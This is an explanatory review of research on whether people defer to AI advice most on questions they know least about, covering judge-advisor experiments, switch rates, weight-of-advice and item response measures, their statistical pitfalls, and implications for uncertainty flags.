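# Do people defer to AI most on the questions they know least about, and where would flagging uncertainty help?

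## The claim and the explanations that compete with it

People who ask an AI system for advice sometimes abandon their own answer and adopt the system's. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have studied this behaviour since conversational assistants such as ChatGPT came into general use, and researchers had earlier studied much the same thing in people who worked alongside automatic machinery. A common view, the weakness account, is that people defer to the AI most on the questions they know least about. A competing view, the fluency account, is that people defer because the answer sounds smooth, detailed and assured, regardless of what they know. The disagreement matters to a company that wants to warn users about doubtful answers, because it has to decide which answers should carry the warning.

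Suppose an electrician asks an AI assistant what thickness of cable to run to a workshop sixty metres from the house, and how long her landlord has to return a deposit. She has sized cables for years and already has a figure in mind, but she has only a hunch about deposits. Both replies are tidy, show no sign of doubt and contradict what she was thinking. If the weakness account is right, she keeps her own figure for the cable and adopts the assistant's answer about the deposit. If the fluency account is right, she adopts both answers because they read equally well. She would have kept her hunch about the deposit, despite knowing little about the subject, if that reply had been rambling and hesitant.

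### Terms

Deference means giving the AI's answer as one's own when one would otherwise have answered differently or not at all. If the electrician already thought the landlord had a month, and the assistant also answered a month, she has not deferred, though she may feel reassured. Deference is a behaviour, and people can defer with or without much trust in the AI. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, similarly treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Overreliance is adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

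Competence is the probability that a given user answers a given question correctly without the AI. The electrician's competence is high on one of her questions and low on the other. Self-confidence is the user's own estimate of that probability, and it may be wrong. When people decide whether to defer, they can consult their self-confidence but not their competence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 90 students a set of 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. The students were right 47% of the time, slightly below chance, but their average confidence was 64%.

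Fluency is how easily a reader takes in a text. In everyday use the word can also refer to detail and an assured tone, and the fluency account covers all three.

A fallback is what a user does instead of deferring: use their own answer, check elsewhere, or decline to answer. People seem to overlook the last option when an AI is available. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 310 people about obscure visual details in films. Participants without an AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could consult one.

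An uncertainty flag is any notice, in words, numbers or markings, that a particular AI answer may be wrong. The standard warning under a chat window that AI can make mistakes does not count, because it applies to every answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) showed 200 people this kind of warning while they planned events such as a camping trip. When participants asked for the AI's advice, 53% of the plans they then submitted had a textual similarity to it of more than 80%.

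### The judge-advisor experiment

Most evidence on advice comes from a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. In the procedure that *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes, a participant (the judge) first answers alone, then receives advice, then gives a final answer. The experimenter compares the two answers, because the final answer alone wouldn't show whether the judge deferred to the advice or already agreed with it.

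Jones and colleagues use a recent version in which participants answered 30 questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with an AI that the experimenters had instructed to argue for one option. After each conversation, they answered that question again.

This design could understate how much people defer outside the laboratory, where the electrician would probably ask first and think afterwards. Someone who has just committed to an answer may hold on to it more firmly than someone who never formed one. The design also leaves out people who would have had no answer, unless the experimenter lets them say so.

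### Three versions of the claim

The claim that people defer to AI most where they know least often combines several claims. A typical version, from the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), is that users who lack expertise in a task tend to rely more heavily, and inappropriately, on AI advice, especially as the task grows more complex. This version contains at least three claims, and a study could confirm one while refuting another.

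The difficulty claim compares questions for a single person. It holds that the electrician defers more as questions get harder for her.

The knowledge claim is that, among people who ask about the cable, those who know least about wiring defer most. This could be false even if the difficulty claim were true of every one of them. An apprentice may trust his wrong rule of thumb more than the electrician trusts her correct figure, because he doesn't realize how little he knows. If novices instead deferred more than experts on everything, but equally on easy and hard questions, the knowledge claim would be true and the difficulty claim false.

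The error claim is that people adopt the AI's mistakes most often on the subjects they know least about. People could defer more on those subjects without being more likely to adopt a wrong answer. Suppose that on her weak subjects the electrician adopts 80% of the assistant's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, because good explanations persuade her and bad ones usually do not. On her strong subjects she adopts 30% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The error claim therefore also requires that people who lack knowledge lack the means to tell a good answer from a bad one, which is plausible but needs its own evidence.

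Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, summarise earlier research as showing that novices tend to follow even poor advice and experts tend to discount even good advice. This supports both the knowledge claim and the error claim. They add that the pattern depends mainly on how competent people feel. If so, the weakness account is true only to the extent that people who are weak on a question also feel weak on it.

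### When deferring is sensible

Suppose the electrician would answer 30 out of 100 questions on tenancy law correctly and the assistant would answer 70 correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, following the assistant every time would correct 49 of her wrong answers and replace 9 of her right answers with wrong ones. The other 42 wouldn't change her score, because she and the assistant would both be right or both be wrong.

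Deferring to the assistant on questions people know little about is therefore not in itself an error. She adopted a wrong answer from the assistant 30 times, which would look like heavy overreliance to an observer who counted only those cases, but she would have been wrong on 21 of them anyway. On cables, where she might be right 95% of the time on her own, deferring in the same way to an equally accurate assistant would leave her with 25 fewer correct answers in every hundred.

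The calculation applies only if she has no better fallback than her own guess. If she could look up the rule in two minutes, or leave the question open until she had asked someone, those 21 answers would matter. The calculation also uses the assistant's 70% for all tenancy questions, but the assistant may be excellent on deposits and poor on evictions, and she has no easy way to find out.

In judge-advisor experiments with human advisers, people more often take too little advice than too much. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would perform better and earn more if they gave advice more weight, but argues that their caution may still be reasonable because trusting too easily can turn out very badly outside the experiment.

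Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, which makes it hard to tell whether a drop in independent judgment is a failure. To address this, they asked about film details that their AI model almost always got wrong. In one of their experiments with no money at stake, people without the AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, and people with access to it answered 10% correctly. Deference clearly made those participants much less accurate, but it is less clear whether it was unreasonable, since they had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

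Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the AI's accuracy instead. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Participants were plainly adopting bad answers, but on those figures, relying on the AI like this would have raised their average score if it had been right on more than three problems in eight. This assumes people would behave the same way if the AI were right more or less often.

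### Fluency, effort and general belief

The fluency account starts from an old finding that people treat the ease of reading a statement as a sign that it is true. This sign was somewhat useful with human authors, because writing a polished explanation of deposit law took knowledge and effort. A language model's writing is polished whether or not the content is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that users can therefore mistake polish for reliability. An assured tone may have a similar effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) proposes that the mechanism is the "confidence heuristic", by which people take a confident communicator to be more knowledgeable and credible. The same study found that neither length nor complexity was enough on its own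 to persuade.

There is less direct evidence. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) reports an experiment with 81 people in which fluent false texts received an average rating of 6.28 and true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants apparently could not tell them apart. This fits the fluency account, but it also fits the weakness account, because the participants may have known too little about the subjects to do better.

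Both accounts can also be true. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), users who lack expertise or are unwilling to make an effort inevitably rely on surface cues such as fluency. On that view, the electrician judges the cable answer by its content and the deposit answer by its style. Testing her on cables, the subject she knows well, would then distinguish the accounts. If a polished wrong answer about cables sways her as much as one about deposits, lack of knowledge is not the explanation.

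A third explanation is that people defer to save effort. An electrician who knows how to size a cable for a long run may still accept the assistant's figure because the calculation would take her ten minutes. Shaw and Nave distinguish handing over a discrete task on purpose, as with a calculator, from "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt the AI's judgment as their own with hardly any scrutiny. Motivation does seem to make some difference. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid for correct answers and charged for wrong ones, participants consulted the AI on 4.93 of six film questions, down from 5.44. The change was small, but the payment could not have taught them anything about films, so something other than knowledge affected how often they consulted the AI.

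People may also start with a general belief that the AI is good at everything, and apply it to whatever they ask. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the AI was high from the first conversations and fell only when participants saw evidence of its mistakes. With no feedback, an AI that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 48% of the time, against 38% for one that was always right. In another of their experiments, participants went along with an AI adviser 83% of the time and with a human one 65% of the time. They discussed only questions they had answered with high confidence, so feeling unsure of the answer is unlikely to explain the result. General belief in the AI may not explain it either, because the AI may have written better arguments than the human advisers.

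### Trust weighed against self-confidence

The idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves comes from 1990s research on industrial automation, especially by John Lee and Neville Moray. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, the dissertation behind much of that work, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators could control parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on those ratings and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers.

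Colombatto and colleagues found the same pattern with generative AI. Participants who were more confident in the AI asked for its advice more often, and those who were more confident in their own planning asked less often. The weakness account and the general-belief explanation each concern one of these two kinds of confidence. Both kinds are feelings, though, and an operator's actual skill matters only through what the operator believes about it. The plant experiments also could not have revealed an effect of prose style, however strong that effect may be in a chatbot, because the pump controller did not write prose.

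### Why the cause matters for flags

If the weakness account is right, the electrician is most likely to defer on the deposit question. But if a flag there sends her back to her own hunch, she will probably be wrong. If fluency is the cause, she is just as likely to accept a bad answer about cables, where a flag would send her back to a figure she can rely on. If she defers to save effort, a flag helps only if it gets her to do the ten-minute sum. And if she believes the assistant is good at everything, she may need to see it fail a few times before a flag on any one answer means much to her.

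A design choice can also affect different users in opposite ways. Wolczynski and colleagues compared two AIs that gave advice on a series of personal-finance decisions. One advised on every decision. The other withheld its advice on some of them, chosen at random, and told users that it advised selectively. The advice was equally good in both cases. The selective AI made people who rated their own expertise highly more willing to accept the advice they got, and it tended to make people who rated themselves low less willing, so an average over all users would have hidden both effects.

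## Measuring weakness and deference question by question

To test whether people defer most where they are weakest, a researcher needs to know how likely each person was to get each question right without the AI, and how readily they gave up their own answer for the AI's. The researcher has to estimate both, because all they see is that the electrician thought her landlord had 30 days to return the deposit, that the assistant answered 14, and that she then answered 14 too. Several common ways of making these estimates make weakness and deference look linked when they are not.

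### Estimating competence

The simplest method is to give the questions to a control group without an AI and record how many people get each one right. This measures how hard a question is for the group, but not for any one person. If 60% of the group sizes the cable correctly, that figure understates the electrician's chance of being right and overstates the chance for someone who has never looked inside a fuse box. The estimate is also rough unless the group is large. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged cases with and without an AI's help. In one of them, only five unaided people judged whether each hotel review was genuine. If half of all people would judge a review correctly, more than a third of samples of five would give a figure of 20% or less, or 80% or more.

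The user's own first answer reflects what that person knows about that question, but it gives only one right-or-wrong result. On a two-option question, someone who knows nothing will be right half the time on average, and someone who knows the subject will occasionally miss a question they would normally get right. Asking people how sure they are gives a finer scale, but it measures confidence rather than knowledge.

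A pre-test with different questions from the same field gives a steadier estimate of how much a person knows. It suits the knowledge claim, which compares people, but doesn't help with the difficulty claim, because it gives a person the same score for every question in the field. For example, an electrician who gets 90% on a wiring test may never have had to size a cable for a sixty-metre run.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, combines information about people and questions. It places a person's ability and a question's difficulty on one scale and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the gap between them. *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control* (2025) sets out the one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model:

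P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If the electrician's ability is two units above the difficulty of the cable question, she has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. An apprentice whose ability is one unit below the difficulty has a 27% chance. The model estimates abilities and difficulties from everyone's answers to all the questions, so it can estimate the apprentice's chance on the cable question even if he never answered it.

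The model assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for everyone. In an example from *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), if a history question is harder than a science question, the model implies that it is harder for historians too. But the electrician would find questions about cables easier than questions about deposits, and a housing lawyer would find them harder, so a researcher should fit the model separately for each subject or estimate more than one ability for each person.

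The formula also doesn't account for guessing. It allows the chance of success to fall towards zero, but a person who knows nothing about a two-option question still has a 50% chance. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that an extra guessing parameter is useful here. Setting it at one half would raise the apprentice's chance from 27% to 63%. But then the model couldn't represent trick questions that most people get wrong, and studies of overreliance use a fair number of them.

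Researchers can also apply the model to what people believe about an AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants estimated how well an AI would do on sets of problems, and the researchers used the answers to infer how able participants thought the AI was and how hard they thought each problem would be for it. A researcher who also estimated each person's own competence could check whether someone who defers knows little or simply thinks highly of the AI.

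### Estimating deference

People can ask for advice without deferring to it, so the number of requests, though the easiest thing to count, is an imperfect measure of deference. The electrician might ask about the cable only to check a figure she intends to keep whatever the answer.

A stricter test has people decide whether to hand a question over to the AI before seeing its answer, and they must accept the answer if they do. Ibrahim and colleagues count such delegation as overreliance when it is undesirable, alongside accepting wrong outputs. If the electrician hands over her questions about tenancy but not those about wiring, the polish of the answers can't be the reason, because she hasn't seen them, though polished answers to earlier questions could still have shaped her opinion of the assistant. The test also can't show how she would respond after reading an answer, and people normally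 read a chatbot's answer before deciding whether to accept it.

Most experiments therefore use the judge-advisor design, which shows people the advice. The share of final answers that match the AI's can then greatly overstate how often people switched. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants saw predictions from a panel of AIs. On one task, when the panel was unanimous, 94% of final answers matched it, but participants who started with a different answer switched only 67% of the time. When the panel was split, 67% of final answers matched the majority, and the switch rate was as low as 21%.

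The switch rate is the share of cases of initial disagreement in which the user changes to the AI's answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define it formally as a conditional probability:

switch rate = P(final answer = AI's answer | first answer ≠ AI's answer)

Deference can't be measured when the person and the AI agree, because following the AI and ignoring it lead to the same answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) leaves out cases of agreement because people whose first answer matches the AI's almost always keep it. When a question has more than two options, only a switch to the AI's answer counts as deference. Someone who switches to a third answer has not deferred, though the AI may have made her doubt her first one.

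The switch rate is more useful when calculated separately for right and wrong advice. In Berger and colleagues' data, people and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Confusingly, these outcomes have different names in different frameworks. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "correct AI reliance" in one framework and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

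The two rates also allow a researcher to separate a general readiness to switch from an ability to tell good advice from bad. Berger and colleagues do this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Write H for the switch rate when the AI is right, F for the rate when it is wrong, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then:

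discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is about 0.43 and c about 0.63. A d′ of zero would mean that people couldn't tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means that they lean towards keeping their own answer. As a claim about deference, the weakness account predicts that c falls as competence falls. The error claim depends on both c and d′.

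### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If the electrician first says 30 days, sees 14 and settles on 22, the weight is (22 − 30) / (14 − 30), or 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she kept her 30 and 1 if she adopted the 14.

The formula fails when her first answer is the same as the advice, because it divides by zero. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, Wang and Du (2018) ran three experiments in which people estimated the number of coins in a glass, and had to discard between 0.67% and 4.64% of the values for this reason. The switch rate also leaves out these cases of initial agreement.

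First answers close to the advice cause a subtler problem, because small changes can push the weight of advice outside the range of 0 to 1. If someone starts at 15 days, sees advice of 14 and ends on 13, the weight is 2. If they end on 16, it is −1. Wang and Du followed the usual practice of changing values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which affected 2.67% to 4.17% of their observations. This can make people appear to defer when they haven't. Suppose someone starts at 16 days, ignores the advice of 14, and then moves a day up or down at random. The possible weights are −0.5 and 0.5, which average to zero. Changing the negative weight to 0 raises the average to 0.25.

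On easy questions, first estimates are more likely to be close to the advice, so this error would tend to hide an effect of weakness. When Wang and Du blurred some of their photographs, first estimates were further from the advice. Their results held with or without a statistical adjustment for this distance. A researcher could also exclude trials in which the first estimate and the advice are nearly equal.

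An average weight can also fail to match what any individual did. In Wang and Du's first experiment it was 0.24, which might mean that everyone moved about a quarter of the way toward the advice, or that about a quarter of people adopted it and the rest didn't move. Earlier research they cite found that people often don't move at all, sometimes move about halfway and sometimes adopt the advice completely. Only those who adopt it completely have deferred in the sense of giving the AI's answer as their own, so a study of deference should report how many people responded in each way.

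### Why harder questions produce more switching

The most serious measurement error comes from counting switches without counting disagreements. Suppose that people switch in exactly half of all disagreements, however hard the question, and that their first answers differ from the AI's on 15% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones. This difference in disagreement rates is plausible because on easy questions the person and the AI are usually both right and so give the same answer.

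| Per 100 trials | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer differs from the AI's | 15 | 60 |
| Person switches to the AI's answer | 7.5 | 30 |
| Final answer matches the AI's | 92.5 | 70 |
| Switch rate | 50% | 50% |

When participants disagreed with the AI, they were equally likely to switch to its answer on easy and hard questions, but they disagreed more often on hard ones. This difference in disagreement alone moves two measures of deference in opposite directions. Switches as a share of all trials rise from 7.5% on easy questions to 30% on hard ones, which would suggest a fourfold rise in deference and strongly support the weakness account. The share of final answers that match the AI's falls from 92.5% to 70%, which would suggest that people defer less on hard questions.

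A company that wants to know how many answers its assistant changes should look at the raw counts, 7.5 and 30. But neither count shows that people give in more easily when they know less.

Dividing by the number of disagreements removes this error but makes the estimates less precise. A participant who answers fifteen easy questions will disagree with the AI on only two or three of them, so an experiment needs many more easy trials than hard ones to estimate both switch rates equally well.

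Overall switch rates can also mislead, because the share of disagreements in which the AI is right can vary with difficulty. Suppose an AI answers two-option questions and is right 90% of the time on both easy and hard ones, with mistakes unrelated to people's own. If people are right on 94% of the easy questions, the AI will be wrong in most easy disagreements. If they are right on 60% of the hard ones, the AI will be right in about six in seven hard disagreements. If people then adopt the AI's right answers 34% of the time and its wrong ones 20% of the time, as in Berger and colleagues' data, whatever the difficulty, they will switch in 25% of easy disagreements and 32% of hard ones, even though they are no more willing to accept either kind of advice on hard questions. Calculating switch rates separately for right and wrong advice removes the difference.

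### Using one answer for two purposes

Many experiments collect a first answer to every question, which makes it convenient to judge from that same answer both whether the person was weak on the question and whether she later switched. This creates a false link between weakness and switching through regression to the mean, where an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one because luck contributed to the first.

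Suppose the electrician has a 70% chance of being right on each of a long list of two-option questions, and she answers them all afresh the second time without reading the AI's advice. A researcher classes the questions she first got wrong as her weak ones. When she disagreed with the AI on those, the AI was right, so she has a 70% chance of switching to its answer on the second attempt. When she disagreed with it on the questions she first got right, the AI was wrong, so she has a 30% chance of switching to its answer. The researcher would report a switch rate of 70% where she is weak and 30% where she is strong, even though the advice had no effect on her answers.

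Real people remember their recent answers, so the effect is much smaller when they answer again immediately. It could be larger after a delay. In one of the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, doctors diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos without advice, then again with an AI's advice at least two weeks later. Some of the changes counted as accepting advice may be ordinary inconsistency.

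The same problem arises when researchers sort people instead of questions. Berger and colleagues divided participants into thirds by their accuracy without the AI, then measured how each third did with the AI on the same cases. In the study on spotting faked videos, each participant judged about ten videos. Someone whose true accuracy is 70% will get five or fewer out of ten right 15% of the time, and so could be grouped with the weak performers through bad luck. Such people would improve on a second attempt even without advice. The overall comparisons in *Beyond AI advice* don't depend on this sorting, but a claim that weaker people gain more from advice would.

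The main remedy is to estimate competence without using the answer that determines whether the person switched, for example from the control group's accuracy, a pre-test, or an item response model fitted without that answer. A comparison group that answers every question twice with no advice in between also helps. If people switch to the AI's answer 10% of the time without seeing it, only about 30 percentage points of a 40% switch rate with advice are due to deference. This comparison has to be made separately for easy and hard questions, because people probably change their minds more often when they are unsure.

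### When the AI finds the same questions hard

Questions that people find hard may be hard or easy for an AI, depending on the subject, and either pattern confuses the comparison. If the assistant is often wrong on difficult points of tenancy law, the electrician may reject more of its answers there because they are worse, which would hide a real tendency to defer on weak subjects. If the assistant is unusually good at those points, she may accept more of its answers because they are more convincing.

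The remedy is to assign right and wrong advice to questions at random. Srinivasan and Thomason did this with a simulated assistant. For each problem, they drew a confidence level between 50% and 95%, then made the advice correct with that probability, whatever the problem was. Their well-calibrated assistant was right 71% of the time.

Random draws can still put more wrong advice on the hard questions by chance, so it is safer to fix the proportions in advance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fixed them for a different comparison. Its AI gave separate assessments based on an image and on a list of attributes, and its advice was right 75% of the time both when the two assessments agreed and when they conflicted. Participants therefore could not tell from agreement between the assessments whether the advice was right. A study of weakness could likewise make the advice right equally often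 on easy and hard questions.

An AI that contradicted every first answer would produce plenty of disagreements. But on two-option questions, it would be wrong whenever the participant was right, so its errors would be mostly on easy questions.

Random assignment makes the AI less realistic, because real assistants rarely get very easy questions wrong. A participant who sees such a mistake may stop trusting the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants after every problem whether the AI had been right, and asked how much they now trusted it. Doctors went on to accept 26% of its wrong diagnoses after reporting high trust, compared with 8% after reporting lower trust. A mistake on one question can therefore change how a person treats advice on the next, and a run of obviously bad advice on easy questions would affect responses to the hard ones that followed. Shuffling the questions spreads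 this effect evenly, and withholding feedback until the end should reduce it.

### First answers as commitments

People may hold on to a stated answer more when they feel sure of it. That could distort the comparison between easy and hard questions, which would still be valid if the tendency lowered the switch rate by the same amount on every question. The electrician, for example, may keep a cable size she has just written down but give up a guess about deposits, even though she would have accepted both of the assistant's answers had she seen them first.

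In an experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction straight away, while others made their own first and could then revise it. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. But Guo and colleagues calculated that the best achievable scores differed, so similar accuracy may not mean that both groups used the advice equally well. Wang and Du cite experiments in which people gave advice too little weight even when they received it before seeing the task, so commitment to an earlier answer can't explain those results.

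One remedy is to skip first answers and compare, question by question, a control group that answers alone with a second group that sees the advice from the start. Berger and colleagues used this method for studies in which different people worked with and without the AI. If 40% of the control group disagrees with the AI on a question but only 25% of the advised group does, the advice has removed 15 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 37.5%. Because this is a group estimate, researchers can't use it to tell which people deferred.

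Their acceptance rate needs a change before anyone uses it to compare easy and hard questions, because they set it to zero when everyone in the control group agreed with the AI. Such agreement is most common on easy questions, where the zero would make deference look low even though nobody had anything to defer about. Those questions should be excluded, as they are from the switch rate.

Randomly assigning participants to answer either before or after seeing advice would show how much committing to an answer first matters on each kind of question. Those who answer first should be able to say they don't know, or the study will miss the questions people know least about. The study should report these cases separately, since taking an answer when you have none may be quite different from giving up one you had.

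### Conversations without a first answer

Outside experiments, people usually ask the AI before they have written anything down. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to measure reliance in that situation. In autumn 2023, they had students in some university science, mathematics and economics sessions work on quizzes for half an hour with ChatGPT instead of their human study partners. They analysed 315 conversations from 182 students.

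The researchers gave each conversation four yes-or-no labels in place of a first answer: whether ChatGPT's replies were correct, whether they were relevant to the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the student's final answer was right. Teaching assistants marked the final answers. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned the other three labels and agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time on a small set of test cases. By these labels, students followed ChatGPT in about 52% of conversations.

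This figure is not a rate of deference, because students count as having followed the advice even if they already knew the right formula and checked it with ChatGPT before using it. The measure is close to the share of final answers that match the AI's, so it has the same weakness. In the earlier example, that share fell from 92.5% on easy questions to 70% on hard ones with no change in how people handled disagreement. A field study could likewise find that students follow ChatGPT most on the material they know best, only because they already agree with it.

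The labels themselves are also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues report 30 conversations in which students followed a wrong reply, yet in 17 of them the student's final answer was right. The labelling instructions may partly explain this. One error anywhere in a conversation made the whole conversation count as incorrect, so the student may have followed a part without the error.

In the opposite case, ChatGPT was correct and relevant and the student followed it, but the final answer was still wrong. This was the most common outcome, with 66 conversations. The paper's example is a student who asked for the formula linking heat and entropy, received it, and submitted 100/20, where another student correctly submitted 100/293. The paper attributes the error to the student not following ChatGPT, which contradicts the category's definition. The student seems to have used the formula but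 left the temperature in Celsius rather than kelvin. Whether that counts as following ChatGPT depends on whether the advice was the formula or the whole solution.

Ibrahim and colleagues write that deference is hard to measure in a long conversation because a person may accept an argument but reject the recommendation, or adopt one paragraph and rewrite the next. They suggest comparing a user's drafts with the final text and recording whether the user opens the sources. Only a draft written before the conversation could serve as the user's first answer, because the AI may already have influenced later drafts.

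Zheng and colleagues also found that students whose messages closely resembled the quiz question were more likely to follow ChatGPT. Perhaps students with no idea how to start copy the question and accept the reply, which would fit the weakness account. Or perhaps a full question gets a more usable reply. Quiz answers from similar students without ChatGPT would help decide between these explanations by showing which questions students find hard and how often they reach ChatGPT's answer on their own.

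## Whether people defer more as questions get harder

If people defer more on harder questions, the electrician will defer to the assistant more readily about deposits than about cables. Psychologists looked for this pattern with human advisers long before chatbots existed, and broadly found it. Later researchers replaced the human adviser with an algorithm or an AI, but few also varied question difficulty.

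### Human advisers

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, credit Gino and Moore's 2007 paper, *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice*, with showing that people rely more on advice as tasks get harder. Wang and Du tested the same idea in their coin-counting experiment by randomly assigning 49 people to see blurred photographs and 45 to see clear ones. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the blurred photographs and 0.36 for the clear ones, so people moved somewhat further towards the advice when they could see less, but still less than halfway on average. The difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance.

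Wang and Du also looked at why this happened. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's confidence in their own estimates averaged 3.01 with blurred pictures and 3.52 with clear ones, while their trust in the advice was almost the same (3.40 and 3.37). They linked part of the extra movement toward the advice to lower self-confidence and found no reliable contribution from trust. This fits the weakness account, but the evidence is thin. The estimated contribution of self-confidence was between 0.00 and 0.07 on the weight-of-advice scale. The experimenters also changed the pictures rather than confidence itself, so some other effect of blurring could be responsible.

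### Advice labelled as an algorithm's

Bogert and colleagues ran three online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Each person estimated the number of people in each of ten crowd photographs, five easy and five hard. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one. After their first estimate, participants saw a number falsely attributed to either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the number was always the true count, whichever source was named.

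In the first experiment, each of the 530 participants saw only one of the two labels. They gave advice 0.150 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. If someone first guessed 1,000 people and then saw advice of 2,000, that extra weight would move their final estimate 150 people closer to the advice.

When the researchers estimated the rise for crowd advice separately, it was 0.132. It fell to 0.081 when they controlled for factors such as the accuracy of people's first estimates and their confidence in them. Doubt about one's own answer may therefore explain a good part of the effect of difficulty. It could explain more than the controls removed, because participants rated their confidence on only a four-point scale. The accuracy measure was also limited because it ranked people against others who saw the same picture, so it didn't reflect everyone doing worse on the hard ones.

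The paper's title refers to a different and much smaller effect: people's preference for the algorithm over the crowd grew as the pictures got harder. The extra weight given to the algorithm on hard pictures was 0.036 in the first experiment, 0.038 in the second and 0.037 in the third, or fewer than 40 people in the example above. In the second experiment, 514 people saw both labels, and they showed no reliable preference for the algorithm on easy pictures. In the third, half of the advice was double the true count. The effect survived controls for accuracy and confidence. Bogert and colleagues call it substantial, but it is only about a quarter of the size of the effect of difficulty itself. People relied more on advice from either source when the pictures were hard, and this increase was only slightly larger for the algorithm. Even that small difference is disputed. Bogert and colleagues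 cite one earlier study in which difficulty didn't affect people's preference for algorithms, and another in which people relied on algorithms less as tasks got harder.

The advice was a bare number, so smooth writing can't explain why people relied on it more for hard pictures. Their beliefs about machines might explain some of the increase. Someone could reasonably expect a computer to be much better than a person at counting 5,000 heads but no better at counting 15. She would then follow the algorithm more on hard pictures even if she were no less sure of her own estimate. It is harder to see why that belief would also make her follow a crowd of other people.

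It is also unclear how Bogert and colleagues calculated the weight of advice. Their printed formula ignores the direction of movement, so it would count someone who moved away from the advice as having followed it. If people revise hard estimates more erratically, this would exaggerate the effect of difficulty. However, they also mention excluding weights below −1, which the printed formula cannot produce, so they may have used the ordinary version.

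The third experiment offers some evidence on the claim that people adopt the AI's mistakes most often where they know least. Participants gave correct advice 0.11 more weight than advice that was double the true count, and picture difficulty changed this gap by 0.146. By the coding the paper describes, the gap closed on hard pictures, which would mean that people could no longer tell a correct count from a doubled one. This reading is tentative because the paper's wording leaves the direction of the change unclear.

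### Deciding when to ask

In these estimation tasks, people saw advice whether or not they wanted it. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) let people decide when to consult an algorithm. In its second experiment, 162 students watched a field of moving dots and judged whether the dots that moved together were going left or right. On easy trials, enough dots moved together for students to be right about 95% of the time. On hard trials, hardly any did, and students practising without help were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. During the main task, they could press a key to see the algorithm's answer after a one-second wait. The researchers truthfully told them that the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard trials.

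Students who had practised only on easy trials asked for the algorithm's answer on 8% of easy trials and 30% of hard ones. Those who had also practised on hard trials asked for it on 8% of easy trials and 40% of hard ones. In a third experiment with 65 students, everyone practised on both kinds, and after each block of trials they saw the algorithm's score next to their own. Requests rose to 11–17% of easy trials, depending on the group, and to 47–56% of hard ones.

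This is by far the clearest gradient in these experiments. Participants knew that the algorithm was no better on hard trials than on easy ones, so they presumably asked more often because they rated their own chances lower. They also tended to accept its answers. On hard trials where students asked for help, average agreement with the algorithm was at least 83% in every group, whether its answer was right or wrong. Someone who was guessing would have agreed half the time anyway. If these students would otherwise have guessed, they switched to its answer in at least 33 of the 50 cases per hundred where they would have disagreed, or about two-thirds.

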